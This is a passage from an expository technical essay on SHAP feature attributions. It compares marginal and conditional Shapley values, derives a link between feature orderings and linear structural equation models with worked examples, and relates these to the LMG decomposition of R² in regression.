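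### The case for conditioning

Aas and colleagues start from the idea that v(S) should be the best estimate of the prediction for someone who knows only the inputs in S. If "best" means having the smallest average squared error, that estimate is the conditional expectation. The marginal estimate of 10.5 trips allows for the possibility that Dev is ten, which someone who knows he has a licence should rule out.

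They also showed that the choice can reverse an explanation. They trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts, many of them strongly correlated, and combined the inputs into twelve groups. For one customer, the same group was the largest reason for a higher predicted risk under the conditional estimate and the largest reason for a lower predicted risk under Kernel SHAP.

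Both Aas et al. and Janzing et al. ran simulations to support their side, but these settle very little, because each group's choice of correct answer determined which method did better. Aas et al. took the conditional values as the truth and found that Kernel SHAP did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation between three inputs exceeded 0.05. Janzing et al. took βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) as the truth and found that the conditional values had larger errors.

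*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes a more informative test, because its correct answer doesn't depend on either formula. (The "data manifold" is the region of possible inputs where real cases lie.) They generated 10,000 points with 20 inputs each. In 99% of them, all 20 inputs were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the other 1%, the first five inputs were close to the opposite value from the rest. A standard outlier detector identified these points perfectly, and a correct explanation should give the five largest credits to the five inputs that break the pattern.

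Marginal SHAP failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had almost no noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. The marginal method combines parts of different points, and combining a point near 0 with a point near 1 produces an outlier, so the method repeatedly created outliers like those it was meant to explain. This test is about as hard as possible for marginal SHAP because the inputs are almost copies of one another.

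Frye and colleagues also argue that two models with the same outputs on all real data should get the same explanation. They trained a network on census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to reduce its direct use of sex. The new network made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal credit for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks. An auditor relying on marginal SHAP might have concluded that the adjustment had removed the sex bias.

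In their last experiment, they used survey data to train a model to predict whether people had taken LSD, based on which of ten other drugs those people had taken. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten inputs and calculated how much accuracy each drug added on average. These figures matched the conditional values of the original model. This suggests that when a model predicts well, conditional SHAP shows which inputs are informative about the outcome, even if the model makes little direct use of them.

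### True to the model or true to the data

In 2020, Chen and colleagues tried to settle the argument by saying that each side was right for different tasks. They called marginal SHAP "true to the model" because it gives credit only to inputs the model uses, and conditional SHAP "true to the data" because it spreads credit over correlated inputs that carry the same information. They supported this distinction with three experiments on linear models, estimating the conditional values with a faster algorithm they had devised for such models.

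The first used health records of 25,535 people from NHANES, a large American health survey. A linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict whether a person would die within five years. The researchers left body mass index (BMI) out of the model but still calculated its share of the prediction with both methods. Marginal SHAP gave BMI a share of zero. Conditional SHAP gave it a substantial share, because BMI is correlated with inputs such as waist size, and the shares of the other inputs shrank. A conditional explanation therefore depends on which columns the analyst includes, even columns the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues suggest this could help detect bias, since a model can rely on a sensitive characteristic indirectly after its developers have removed it. They add that a simple check of the correlations would also reveal this.

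In the second experiment, they trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

That result was almost inevitable because the model was linear in the log odds of default, the scale used to measure risk. Setting an input to its average therefore lowers the log odds by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its marginal SHAP value, so no other ranking could have done better. The experiment still fairly illustrates what marginal SHAP is good for, if the applicant can change one input without changing the others. But a real applicant who pays off a loan may well end up with less in savings.

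The third experiment was about finding genes that affect a patient's response to a drug. Researchers who do this care about the genes, not any particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response equal to the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a type of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few inputs from each correlated group. When they ranked genes by average SHAP value, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes at each position than the marginal ranking did. If the lasso had dropped one of the 40 and kept a correlated gene instead, conditional SHAP could still give the dropped gene some credit.

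Chen and colleagues got about the same improvement by fitting an elastic net, a related regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs, and explaining it with marginal SHAP. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional values for the lasso took six hours on a laptop. The made-up response was an easy case for causal discovery, since every gene with an effect was in the data and no hidden factor influenced both the genes and the response. The result gives little reason to expect conditional SHAP to find causes in data that don't meet these conditions.

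They concluded that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. That seems right for an applicant who wants to know how a particular score came about, but it is less convincing for an auditor, given what happened with the census network.

### Staying close to the data

Calling marginal SHAP "true to the model" slightly overstates its merits, because the method tests the model on inputs it will never receive. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that marginal SHAP can be uninformative when the data occupy only a thin slice of the possible inputs. Choosing the function's values outside that slice can produce a desired explanation without changing any prediction on real data.

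Several later methods try to keep the intervention but avoid the impossible cases. Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom had written the 2019 paper with Janzing, fill in the unknown inputs as marginal SHAP does, then discard any completed case that falls too far from the data. On their model with one unused input, this method ranked the unused input first for 4% of points, compared with none for marginal SHAP and over 30% for conditional SHAP. They then altered the model only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. Marginal SHAP now ranked that same input first for more than half of the points, and their method did so for about 10%. The user has to choose the distance limit, and a stricter limit gives more protection against odd behaviour outside the data but also gives more credit to unused inputs.

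Rozenfeld suggests comparing each case only with similar cases. In French motor insurance data, young drivers rarely have the best no-claims scores, so the standard method tests the model on many young drivers with improbably good scores. Comparing each driver only with others of the same age avoids this, but it gives age no credit. To give age credit, the analyst has to decide whether age affects the score or the score affects age. The answer is obvious here, but it won't be for many other pairs of inputs.

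Conditional SHAP is harder to apply to continuous inputs than to the four-person table. Hardly any row matches the known values exactly, so the analyst must estimate the conditional distribution, and errors in the estimate carry over into the credits. In a two-input test by Lee and colleagues, 31.8% of Kernel SHAP's coalitions involved impossible pairs. The figure for conditional SHAP should have been zero, but it was 4.8% because the distribution was estimated.

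Ease of understanding may also matter. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts judged several kinds of Shapley explanation. The variant they rated clearest draws every unknown input separately, ignoring even the correlations among the unknown inputs, although this creates more impossible cases than ordinary marginal SHAP.

Software mostly follows the marginal approach. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version for tree-based models, compute marginal values by default, while the shapr package offers many ways to estimate conditional ones. Conditional values are also becoming faster to compute. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) estimated the conditional averages with TabPFN, a network that makes predictions for a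 new table of data without retraining. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests, and in the rest it was nearly as accurate as the best method and took a fraction of the time.

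## One ordering as one linear structural equation model

In the bank example, when income came first, its credit equaled its total effect times its distance from the average. The same holds for debt in the rival SEM, where debt drives income. A unit of debt lowers the score by 3 directly and raises it by 0.5 × 2 = 1 through income, so its total effect is −2. The applicant's debt is 10 units above average, and −2 × 10 = −20 is the credit debt received when it came first.

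The second input also fits the pattern if one counts only the part of its value that the first input did not predict. With debt first, that part of the applicant's income was 15 units, and 2 × 15 = 30.

For any number of inputs, every ordering determines a linear SEM in which each input's credit is its residual (the part of its value that the earlier inputs don't predict) times its total effect on the prediction. Published papers contain most of the pieces, but none of those cited below states the general result, so a derivation follows.

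### Regressing each input on the ones before it

Take an ordering π and number the inputs by their place in it, so that input 1 comes first. Then regress each input on all the inputs before it, measuring everything from its average:

x₁ − μ₁ = e₁
x₂ − μ₂ = b₂₁(x₁ − μ₁) + e₂
x₃ − μ₃ = b₃₁(x₁ − μ₁) + b₃₂(x₂ − μ₂) + e₃

and so on up to input n. The b's are least-squares coefficients and the e's are residuals. (Assume for now that the analyst knows the true means and correlations, so that sampling error doesn't come into it.)

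A least-squares residual is uncorrelated with every input in its regression. So e₃ is uncorrelated with x₁ and x₂, and therefore with e₂, which is a linear combination of them. The same argument applies to every other pair of residuals. Replacing the equals signs with arrows turns the equations into a recursive SEM with uncorrelated errors, in which each variable depends only on earlier ones.

This procedure is called Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) points out that d inputs can be orthogonalized in d! orders, and if the results depend strongly on the order, it is unclear which order to trust.

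To write the equations compactly, put the coefficients into a matrix B_π, with bᵢⱼ in row i and column j and zeros everywhere else. Then

x − μ = B_π(x − μ) + e

and solving for x − μ gives

x − μ = (I − B_π)⁻¹ e

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists, because I − B_π has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it. Taking the covariance matrix of both sides gives

Σ = (I − B_π)⁻¹ D_π (I − B_π)⁻ᵀ

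Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, D_π is a diagonal matrix of the residual variances, and −T means the transpose of the inverse. This factorization is a version of the Cholesky decomposition, which splits a covariance matrix into triangular factors. The SEM reproduces every variance and correlation exactly, because the regressions only rearrange the information in Σ. *Generalized Criterion for Identifiability of Additive Noise Models Using Majorization* (2024) shows that, when the errors are independent, the diagonal entries of D_π are the variances that remain in each variable once the earlier ones are known.

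Each ordering gives only one set of coefficients and error variances, provided that no input is an exact linear function of the others. *Complexity analysis of Bayesian learning of high-dimensional DAG models* (2021) states this result for normal variables. The condition fails if, for example, a bank records income in both pounds and pence. The income column that comes second in the ordering then has a residual of zero, and any later regression can divide the income coefficient between the two columns in infinitely many ways.

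### Different arrows, same covariance matrix

*Concave Penalized Estimation of Sparse Gaussian Bayesian Networks* (Aragam and Zhou, 2014) proves that every recursive linear SEM with uncorrelated errors and the same covariance matrix comes from an ordering. Any such SEM has an order that puts causes before effects. In that order, each error is uncorrelated with the variables before it, and only the coefficients from regressing each variable on the earlier ones make this true. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024) restates the result for methods that learn causal graphs from data.

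The SEMs can look quite different from one another. In Aragam and Zhou's example, X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes X₃, with both coefficients equal to 1 and every error variance equal to 1. The ordering X₁, X₃, X₂ turns this chain into an SEM with three arrows instead of two:

X₁ ← e₁
X₃ ← X₁ + e₃
X₂ ← 0.5 × X₁ + 0.5 × X₃ + e₂

The error variances are now 1 for X₁, 2 for X₃ and 0.5 for X₂. Raising X₂ by one unit raises X₃ by one unit in the chain, but doesn't change X₃ in the new SEM. The two SEMs still have the same covariance matrix, as the bank's two SEMs did.

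Two orderings can also share an SEM. In this example, neither X₁ nor X₃ helps predict the other once X₂ is known, so the two orderings that start with X₂ give the same SEM. The six orderings therefore yield five different SEMs, and an average over orderings counts the shared one twice. If the inputs are all uncorrelated, every ordering gives the same SEM, with no arrows between the inputs.

### Total effect times residual

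The matrix (I − B_π)⁻¹ contains the total effects. To see this, expand it as a sum:

(I − B_π)⁻¹ = I + B_π + B_π² + … + B_πⁿ⁻¹

An entry of B_π is the coefficient on a single arrow. An entry of B_π² adds up the products of coefficients along all two-arrow paths from one input to another, an entry of B_π³ does the same for three-arrow paths, and so on. No path has more than n − 1 arrows, because arrows only run forwards in the ordering. The sum therefore covers every directed path, so its entries are total effects by definition.

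Now suppose the prediction function is linear, with coefficients β₁ to βₙ. Its distance from the baseline is the sum of the terms βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). Replacing x − μ with (I − B_π)⁻¹e turns this into a sum over residuals:

f(x) − f(μ) = t₁e₁ + t₂e₂ + … + tₙeₙ

The number tᵢ is the total effect of input i on the prediction, including its effects through later inputs. It is easiest to calculate backwards from the last input, which has only a direct effect, so tₙ = βₙ. For every other input, tᵢ is βᵢ plus the sum of bₖᵢtₖ over all later inputs k.

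An analyst who knows the first k inputs can work out the first k residuals from the regression equations, and the other way round, so the two sets of numbers carry the same information. The remaining residuals are unknown. Suppose that each has an expected value of zero given what the analyst knows. Then the expected prediction is

v({1, …, k}) = f(μ) + t₁e₁ + … + tₖeₖ

and learning input k adds exactly one term:

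v({1, …, k}) − v({1, …, k − 1}) = tₖeₖ

The left-hand side is the conditional credit to input k in this ordering, and the right-hand side is its total effect times its residual.

The closest published result is about a single SEM. In *Sample-Specific Root Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, Strobl and Lasko (2022) look for what first went wrong in a particular patient. They assume the log odds of a diagnosis are a weighted sum of the patient's measurements, and treat the SEM's error terms, not the measurements, as the players in Shapley's game. The Shapley value of an error term then equals the error times its total effect on the log odds. If this value is positive, they call the corresponding measurement a root cause of that patient's disease.

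Strobl and Lasko's errors are independent of one another, so each gets the same credit whatever their order. An input's conditional credit in one ordering is therefore its Strobl–Lasko value in the SEM of that ordering, and its conditional SHAP value is the average of these values over all n! orderings. Strobl and Lasko don't use most of those SEMs, because they want the errors of the true one. They assume that the errors are not normally distributed, which lets their algorithm recover them from the data when there are no hidden common causes.

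### Two inputs in both orders

To check the identity on a small example, let f = x₁ + 2x₂, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The baseline is 0, and the prediction at the point to explain, (1, 1), is 3. Because both variances are 1, the regression coefficient of either input on the other equals their correlation, 0.5.

| | x₁ first | x₂ first |
|---|---|---|
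| Equation for the later input | x₂ ← 0.5x₁ + e₂ | x₁ ← 0.5x₂ + e₁ |
| Total effect of x₁ | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 |
| Residual of x₁ | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Credit to x₁ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Total effect of x₂ | 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 |
| Residual of x₂ | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Credit to x₂ | 1 | 2.5 |

The average credits are 1.25 for x₁ and 1.75 for x₂. Marginal SHAP gives 1 and 2, the direct effects alone.

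Moving an input to the front of the ordering changes its credit in two ways. Its total effect includes its influence through the other input, and its residual becomes its whole distance from the average. For x₁, each change doubles its credit, so it gets four times as much credit when it comes first as when it comes second.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) divides each input's credit in an ordering into a direct part and an indirect part. For a linear model, the direct part is βᵢeᵢ, and the indirect part is what the input adds by changing the expected values of later inputs. When x₁ comes first, its credit of 2 is half direct and half indirect. The last input gets no indirect credit because no inputs come after it.

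### Linear conditional means

The derivation assumed that unknown residuals average zero given the known inputs. Least squares doesn't guarantee this, because it only makes each residual uncorrelated with the earlier inputs. A residual could still be positive on average when an earlier input is very high or very low, and negative in between. The expected value of each input given the earlier ones must therefore be a linear function of them. For the average over all orderings, this must hold whichever inputs are known.

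The condition holds for normally distributed inputs and for some distributions with heavier tails, such as the multivariate t. It can also hold for data that are far from normal. In the travel survey, for example, age is either 10 or 40, and a person either has a licence or doesn't. A straight line can always pass through two averages, so the identity should reproduce the credits for Dev, who is 40 and has a licence.

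Suppose the licence comes first. The licence holder in the survey is 20 years older than the average of the other three people, and each year adds 0.1 trips, so the total effect of a licence is 8 + 2 = 10 trips. A quarter of the people have a licence, which puts Dev 0.75 above average, so his licence gets 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 trips. His age is exactly what the regression predicts from his licence, so his age gets nothing.

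If age comes first, an extra year raises the expected number of licences by 1/60, so the total effect of a year is 0.1 + 8/60, or about 0.233 trips. Dev is 15 years older than average, so his age gets 3.5 trips. The regression predicts half a licence for a 40-year-old, which leaves a residual of 0.5, so his licence gets 8 × 0.5 = 4 trips. Averaged over the two orderings, age gets 1.75 trips and the licence gets 5.75, as in the direct calculation.

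The errors in this example are uncorrelated but not independent. With the licence first, the age residual is 0 for Dev and −10, −10 and +20 for the others, so its spread depends on whether someone has a licence. This doesn't matter when the prediction function is linear, because the result depends only on the averages. If the function were curved, the result would also depend on the spread.

### Why observing equals setting

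Conditional SHAP measures how the expected output changes when we learn an input's value, while a total effect measures how it changes when we set that value. The two differ in most SEMs, as they did when the bank set an applicant's debt. They agree here because each ordering has its own SEM, and we learn the inputs in that SEM's causal order.

Suppose somebody sets the first k inputs to the values x₁ to xₖ. Their equations disappear and the later equations stay as they were, so each later input is a linear function of the earlier ones plus an error that averages zero. Suppose instead that the analyst merely observes these values. The later equations are the same, and their errors still average zero, because the known inputs say nothing about the mean of a later error. For a linear prediction function, then,

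E[f | x₁, …, xₖ] = E[f | do(x₁, …, xₖ)]

Observing a variable usually differs from setting it because the observed value is evidence about the variable's own causes, or about a hidden common cause that also affects other variables. Evidence about the variable's own causes can't matter here, because each of the first k inputs is caused only by earlier inputs and its own error, and these errors affect later inputs only through the first k inputs, which the analyst already knows. Evidence about a hidden common cause can't arise, because the SEM has none.

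*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) gives Pearl's general rule that acting on a variable and observing it have the same consequences when there is no back-door path. A back-door path is a path to the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the variable acted on. The first input in an ordering is the easiest case because it has no causes in the SEM, and *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) notes that intervening on such a variable is the same as conditioning on it.

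Heskes and colleagues prove the equality for orderings that match a known causal graph, and *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also notes it. An ordering always matches the graph of its own SEM, because the SEM's arrows follow the ordering. The result therefore holds for all n! orderings, not only those that agree with the true causes.

The equality fails for inputs that are not at the front, such as debt in the bank's first SEM. It also fails for x₂ in the two-input example when x₁ causes x₂. Observing x₂ = 1 gives an expected prediction of 2.5, but setting x₂ to 1 gives 2. The credit of 2.5 for x₂ is an effect of intervention only in the other SEM, where x₂ causes x₁. No single SEM with an arrow between the two inputs gives both columns of the table.

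An analyst can therefore compute interventional quantities from observational data once an ordering is fixed. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a similar fact to measure how much the noise in each input contributes to a network's output. The method averages only over orderings compatible with a known causal graph, so it needs conditional distributions but no experiments.

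The effects of these interventions need not hold for real applicants. *Transport for Conditional Sampling* (Baptista, Bloem-Reddy and Hosseini, 2026) points out that the equations alone have no causal meaning, since one can write any suitable joint distribution in this form. To interpret them causally, we must also assume that the equations really produced the data and that each equation would stay the same if someone intervened on the other variables. Whether it makes sense to average SEMs that imply different effects for the same intervention is a separate question.

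### Six SEMs for three inputs

In their work on linear models, Chen and colleagues run simulations with the function f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), where the prediction is 6. The inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, so the baseline is 0. Suppose every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5.

The second input in an ordering then has a coefficient of 1/2 on the first, and the third has a coefficient of 1/3 on each of the other two. Since every input equals 1, the residuals depend only on position. They are 1 for the first input, 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for the second, and 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 for the third.

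In the ordering x₁, x₂, x₃, the first input affects the prediction along four paths:

- directly: 1
- through x₂: 1/2 × 2 = 1
- through x₃: 1/3 × 3 = 1
- through x₂ and then x₃: 1/2 × 1/3 × 3 = 0.5

The first input has a total effect of 3.5. The second has a direct effect of 2 and an effect of 1/3 × 3 = 1 through x₃, for a total of 3. The third has only its direct effect of 3. Repeating this for the other orderings gives the following table, where each cell shows the total effect times the residual.

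| Ordering | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Credit to x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 3.5 × 1 = 3.50 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.50 | 3 × 1/3 = 1.00 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 3.5 × 1 = 3.50 | 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 | 3.67 × 1/2 = 1.83 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 2 × 1/2 = 1.00 | 4 × 1 = 4.00 | 3 × 1/3 = 1.00 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 1 × 1/3 = 0.33 | 4 × 1 = 4.00 | 3.33 × 1/2 = 1.67 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1.67 × 1/2 = 0.83 | 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 | 4.5 × 1 = 4.50 |
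| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 1 × 1/3 = 0.33 | 2.33 × 1/2 = 1.17 | 4.5 × 1 = 4.50 |
| Mean | 1.583 | 2.000 | 2.417 |

Each row sums to 6, up to rounding. The means rank the inputs in the same order as their coefficients, but they are closer together than the marginal values of 1, 2 and 3. Chen and colleagues describe this as splitting the credit between correlated inputs.

Credit varies far more between rows than one would guess from the means. The credit to x₁ ranges from 0.33 to 3.5, more than a tenfold difference. In the first row, x₁ gets the most credit and x₃ the least, the reverse of the order of their coefficients. Anyone who believed that x₁ causes x₂ and that both cause x₃ would take the first row as the explanation and find the average misleading.

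If only x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.5 and x₁ is uncorrelated with both, x₁ gets a credit of 1 in every ordering. No arrows lead into or out of it, so its total effect is its coefficient and its residual is its full value. The other two inputs average 2.25 and 2.75. With no correlations at all, every row would be 1, 2, 3 and one ordering would be enough. This explains why Chen and colleagues found that estimates based on a random sample of coalitions settle down more slowly as the correlations rise. (For linear models they avoid repeating the average for every case by computing one matrix in advance.)

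### Any distribution and any prediction function

Linear regressions are not enough when the relationships between inputs are curved, or when the prediction function is. The chain rule of probability replaces them. For any ordering, it writes the joint distribution of the inputs as a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is a recipe for drawing one input given the inputs before it. A computer can follow the recipe by drawing a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and choosing the value of xᵢ that has a share uᵢ of its conditional distribution below it. This gives an equation of the form

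xᵢ ← Tᵢ(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, uᵢ)

with independent errors u₁ to uₙ, so the equations form a recursive SEM. Baptista and colleagues call the whole set of equations the Knothe–Rosenblatt map and show that for normal variables it reduces to the Cholesky decomposition. Running it backwards turns correlated inputs into independent ones. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, describe that reverse operation and note that it has n! versions, one for each ordering.

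Setting the first k inputs removes the first k factors from the product and leaves the rest alone:

p(xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ | do(x₁, …, xₖ)) = p(xₖ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₖ) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

But the right-hand side is also what the chain rule gives for p(xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ | x₁, …, xₖ), the distribution after merely observing the first k inputs. The two distributions are the same, so the expected value of any prediction function is the same under both. The conditional credit to input k in this ordering is therefore

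E[f | do(x₁, …, xₖ)] − E[f | do(x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)]

Both terms hold the earlier inputs at their actual values. The first term also sets input k to its actual value, while the second generates input k from its equation. In both terms, the later inputs respond to the inputs before them. Averaging over the n! orderings gives the conditional SHAP value. The proof requires only that the conditional distributions be well defined at the point in question, so it does not depend on linearity or a normal distribution.

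For a linear SEM and a linear prediction function, the difference is the input's total effect times its residual. In general, it doesn't split into two factors, and an input can get credit even if its value is exactly what the analyst expected. For example, if f = x² and the only input, x, has a standard normal distribution, the baseline is 1. At x = 0 the prediction is 0, so x gets a credit of −1 even though it equals its mean.

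The equations are also no longer unique. For instance, replacing uᵢ with 1 − uᵢ gives a different SEM with the same distributions. The choice of equations doesn't affect the credits, which depend only on the conditional distributions. The choice would matter for a counterfactual question about one person, such as what this applicant's debt would have been with a lower income, because the answer depends on how that person's error enters the equation.

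Rozenfeld's example illustrates the general version. In it, x₁ is normally distributed and x₂ records only whether x₁ is positive. At x₁ = −2, the prediction is −2 and the baseline is 0.40.

If x₁ comes first, the SEM computes x₂ from x₁ with no error, so x₁ gets all the credit, −2.40. If x₂ comes first, a coin flip decides x₂, and x₁ then comes from the positive or the negative half of the normal distribution. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the expected prediction from 0.40 to −0.80, so x₂ gets −1.20, and x₁ gets the remaining −1.20. Averaging over the two orderings gives −1.80 for x₁ and −0.60 for x₂, the conditional SHAP values from the earlier table. A linear regression of x₂ on x₁ would not work here, since at this point it predicts −0.30 for x₂ instead of 0.

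Rozenfeld also shows that, for two inputs, averaging the credits from the two causal directions gives the conditional SHAP values. With more inputs, Rozenfeld describes conditional SHAP as creating causal connections in both directions between every pair of correlated inputs and then averaging them. The result for orderings makes this description more exact, because each ordering sets the directions for all pairs together. Three inputs have three pairs and so eight ways to choose the directions, but two of these form a cycle and match no ordering, which leaves six. Ten inputs have only 3,628,800 orderings, out of about 35 trillion ways to choose the directions.

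## Averaging over orderings in regression analysis

Statisticians were averaging over orderings decades before SHAP, although they were dividing up a regression's R², the share of the variation in an outcome that its inputs account for. Researchers often want to know how much each input contributes to R². Unless the inputs are uncorrelated, the amount each one adds depends on which inputs are already in the regression.

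R²(S) is the R² of a linear regression on the inputs in S. Adding input i raises it by the sequential gain R²(S ∪ {i}) − R²(S), which is never negative because an extra input can't make a least-squares fit worse. The LMG measure averages this gain over all orderings of the inputs, so it is the Shapley value with R² as the value function, and the inputs' shares add up to the R² of the full regression.

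### A measure with many inventors

The initials stand for Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed the measure in a 1980 textbook. William Kruskal made it better known in 1987, although Grömping (2007) says in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* that he mainly suggested a variant whose shares don't add up to the total. Other researchers reinvented the measure under names such as "hierarchical partitioning" and "dominance analysis".

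None of this work started from game theory, but in 1992 Stufken pointed out that hierarchical partitioning gives Shapley values. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) started from game theory in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* and arrived at LMG. They applied the Shapley value to regression because correlated inputs can make the usual measures assign negative contributions to useful inputs.

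The idea of averaging over causal structures may be older still. Coleman's *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) traces such measures back to Sewall Wright's 1921 path analysis. In 1930 Dunlap and Cureton applied Wright's method to all possible causal paths in a linear model, producing perhaps the first importance measure that didn't depend on choosing one path.

### The formula for two inputs

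Suppose an outcome is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus noise, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. (For other variances, multiply each coefficient by its input's standard deviation.) The inputs explain a variance of

β₁² + 2ρβ₁β₂ + β₂²

If x₁ enters first, its regression coefficient also picks up part of the effect of x₂ and becomes β₁ + ρβ₂. Its gain in explained variance is the square of that:

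(β₁ + ρβ₂)² = β₁² + 2ρβ₁β₂ + ρ²β₂²

If x₂ enters first, it explains (β₂ + ρβ₁)² by the same argument. Subtracting this from the total leaves β₁²(1 − ρ²) for x₁. The average of the two gains is Grömping's formula for the share of x₁:

β₁² + ρβ₁β₂ + ½ρ²(β₂² − β₁²)

The first input's share includes its own term, β₁², and half of the joint term, 2ρβ₁β₂. A third term moves variance from the input with the larger effect to the one with the smaller effect, which makes the shares more equal.

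In the example from the previous section, the coefficients are 1 and 2 and the correlation is 0.5, so the explained variance is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

| | x₁ first | x₂ first | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from x₁ | 4 | 0.75 | 2.375 |
| Gain from x₂ | 3 | 6.25 | 4.625 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The formula gives the same share for x₁, 1 + 1 + 0.375 = 2.375. Dividing these figures by the total variance of the outcome, including the noise, gives shares of R².

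*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) pictures the same split as two overlapping circles. Only x₁ can explain 0.75 of the variance, only x₂ can explain 3, and either can explain the remaining 3.25. LMG divides this overlap equally. The circles cannot show a negative overlap. With coefficients of 1 and −2, for instance, x₁ explains nothing on its own but adds 0.75 once x₂ is in the regression.

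### How variance shares relate to SHAP values

Each gain in the table is the variance of a credit from the previous section. When x₁ came first, its credit was its total effect, 2, times its residual, which has variance 1, so the credit's variance is 2² × 1 = 4. When x₁ came second, its total effect was 1 and its residual had variance 0.75, so the credit's variance is 1² × 0.75 = 0.75. The residuals within an ordering are uncorrelated, so the variances of the credits add up, and each new input raises the explained variance by the variance of its own credit.

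The result also holds for nonlinear prediction functions if a coalition's value is the variance of the expected prediction given the coalition's inputs. Owen and Prieur (2016) recommend this value function in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. Engineers call the resulting shares Shapley effects. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, a 2026 simulation study, uses the same definition for prediction with squared error.

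An input's LMG share is therefore the variance of its credit in each ordering, averaged over the orderings. The variance of its SHAP value is a different quantity, because it is computed after the credits are averaged. In the example, the credit to x₁ is 2x₁ in one ordering and x₁ − 0.5x₂ in the other, so its conditional SHAP value is 1.5x₁ − 0.25x₂. The variance of this SHAP value is 1.9375, while the LMG share of x₁ is 2.375. For x₂, the variance is 4.1875 and the LMG share is 4.625.

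Each SHAP variance falls short by 0.4375, which is the average squared distance between an input's credit in one ordering and its mean over both. In general,

LMG share of variance = variance of the SHAP value + average spread of the credit across orderings

The two SHAP variances sum to 6.125 instead of 7. An analyst who squares SHAP values and averages the squares over a data set will therefore understate the LMG shares whenever an input's contribution depends on the ordering.

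Published formulas for f = x₁ show the same gap. Owen and Prieur give the unused input x₂ a Shapley effect of ρ²/2. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) gives it a Shapley measure of ρ²/4, which is the variance of its conditional SHAP value. As the correlation ρ approaches 1, the Shapley effects of the two inputs approach 1/2 each and add up to the full variance, while the variances of their SHAP values approach 1/4 each and add up to only half of it.

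### Two causal diagrams, one regression

Both measures give an unused input a share, and Grömping asks whether they should. She argues from two causal diagrams with three inputs. In the first, x₁ influences x₂ and x₃, and all three influence the outcome. The second swaps the roles of x₁ and x₂, so x₂ influences x₁ and x₃. If all the effects are linear, both diagrams lead to the same regression equation.

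If we remove the arrow from x₁ to the outcome in each diagram, the regression coefficient of x₁ is zero in both, and the regression can't distinguish the two cases. When x₁ influences x₂ and x₃, changing x₁ still changes the outcome through them, so there is no reason to give it a share of zero. A share of zero seems much more reasonable when x₁ is only an effect of x₂, because changing x₁ then does nothing to the outcome.

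A two-input example shows how LMG handles this. Suppose the prediction is 2x₂, where x₂ has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with x₁. The explained variance is then 4. The gain from x₁ is 1 if it enters first and 0 if it enters second, so its LMG share is the average, 0.5. If x₁ causes x₂, it accounts for a quarter of the variance in x₂ and so for 1 of the 4 units, whereas if x₂ causes x₁, it accounts for none. The LMG share is halfway between these two values and comes entirely from the last term of the formula.

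Grömping reads that term as a precaution against uncertainty about the underlying structure. The precaution gets stronger as the inputs become harder to tell apart. With coefficients of 1 and 2 and a correlation close to 1, each input gets about 4.5 of the 9 units of explained variance. Shapley took a similar view of equal weights, calling his value an assessment "based on either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players" (quoted in Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022, *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*).

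A precaution is not an estimate, however. In the two-input example, 0.5 is the wrong answer whichever way the arrow points.

### Feldman's rival measure

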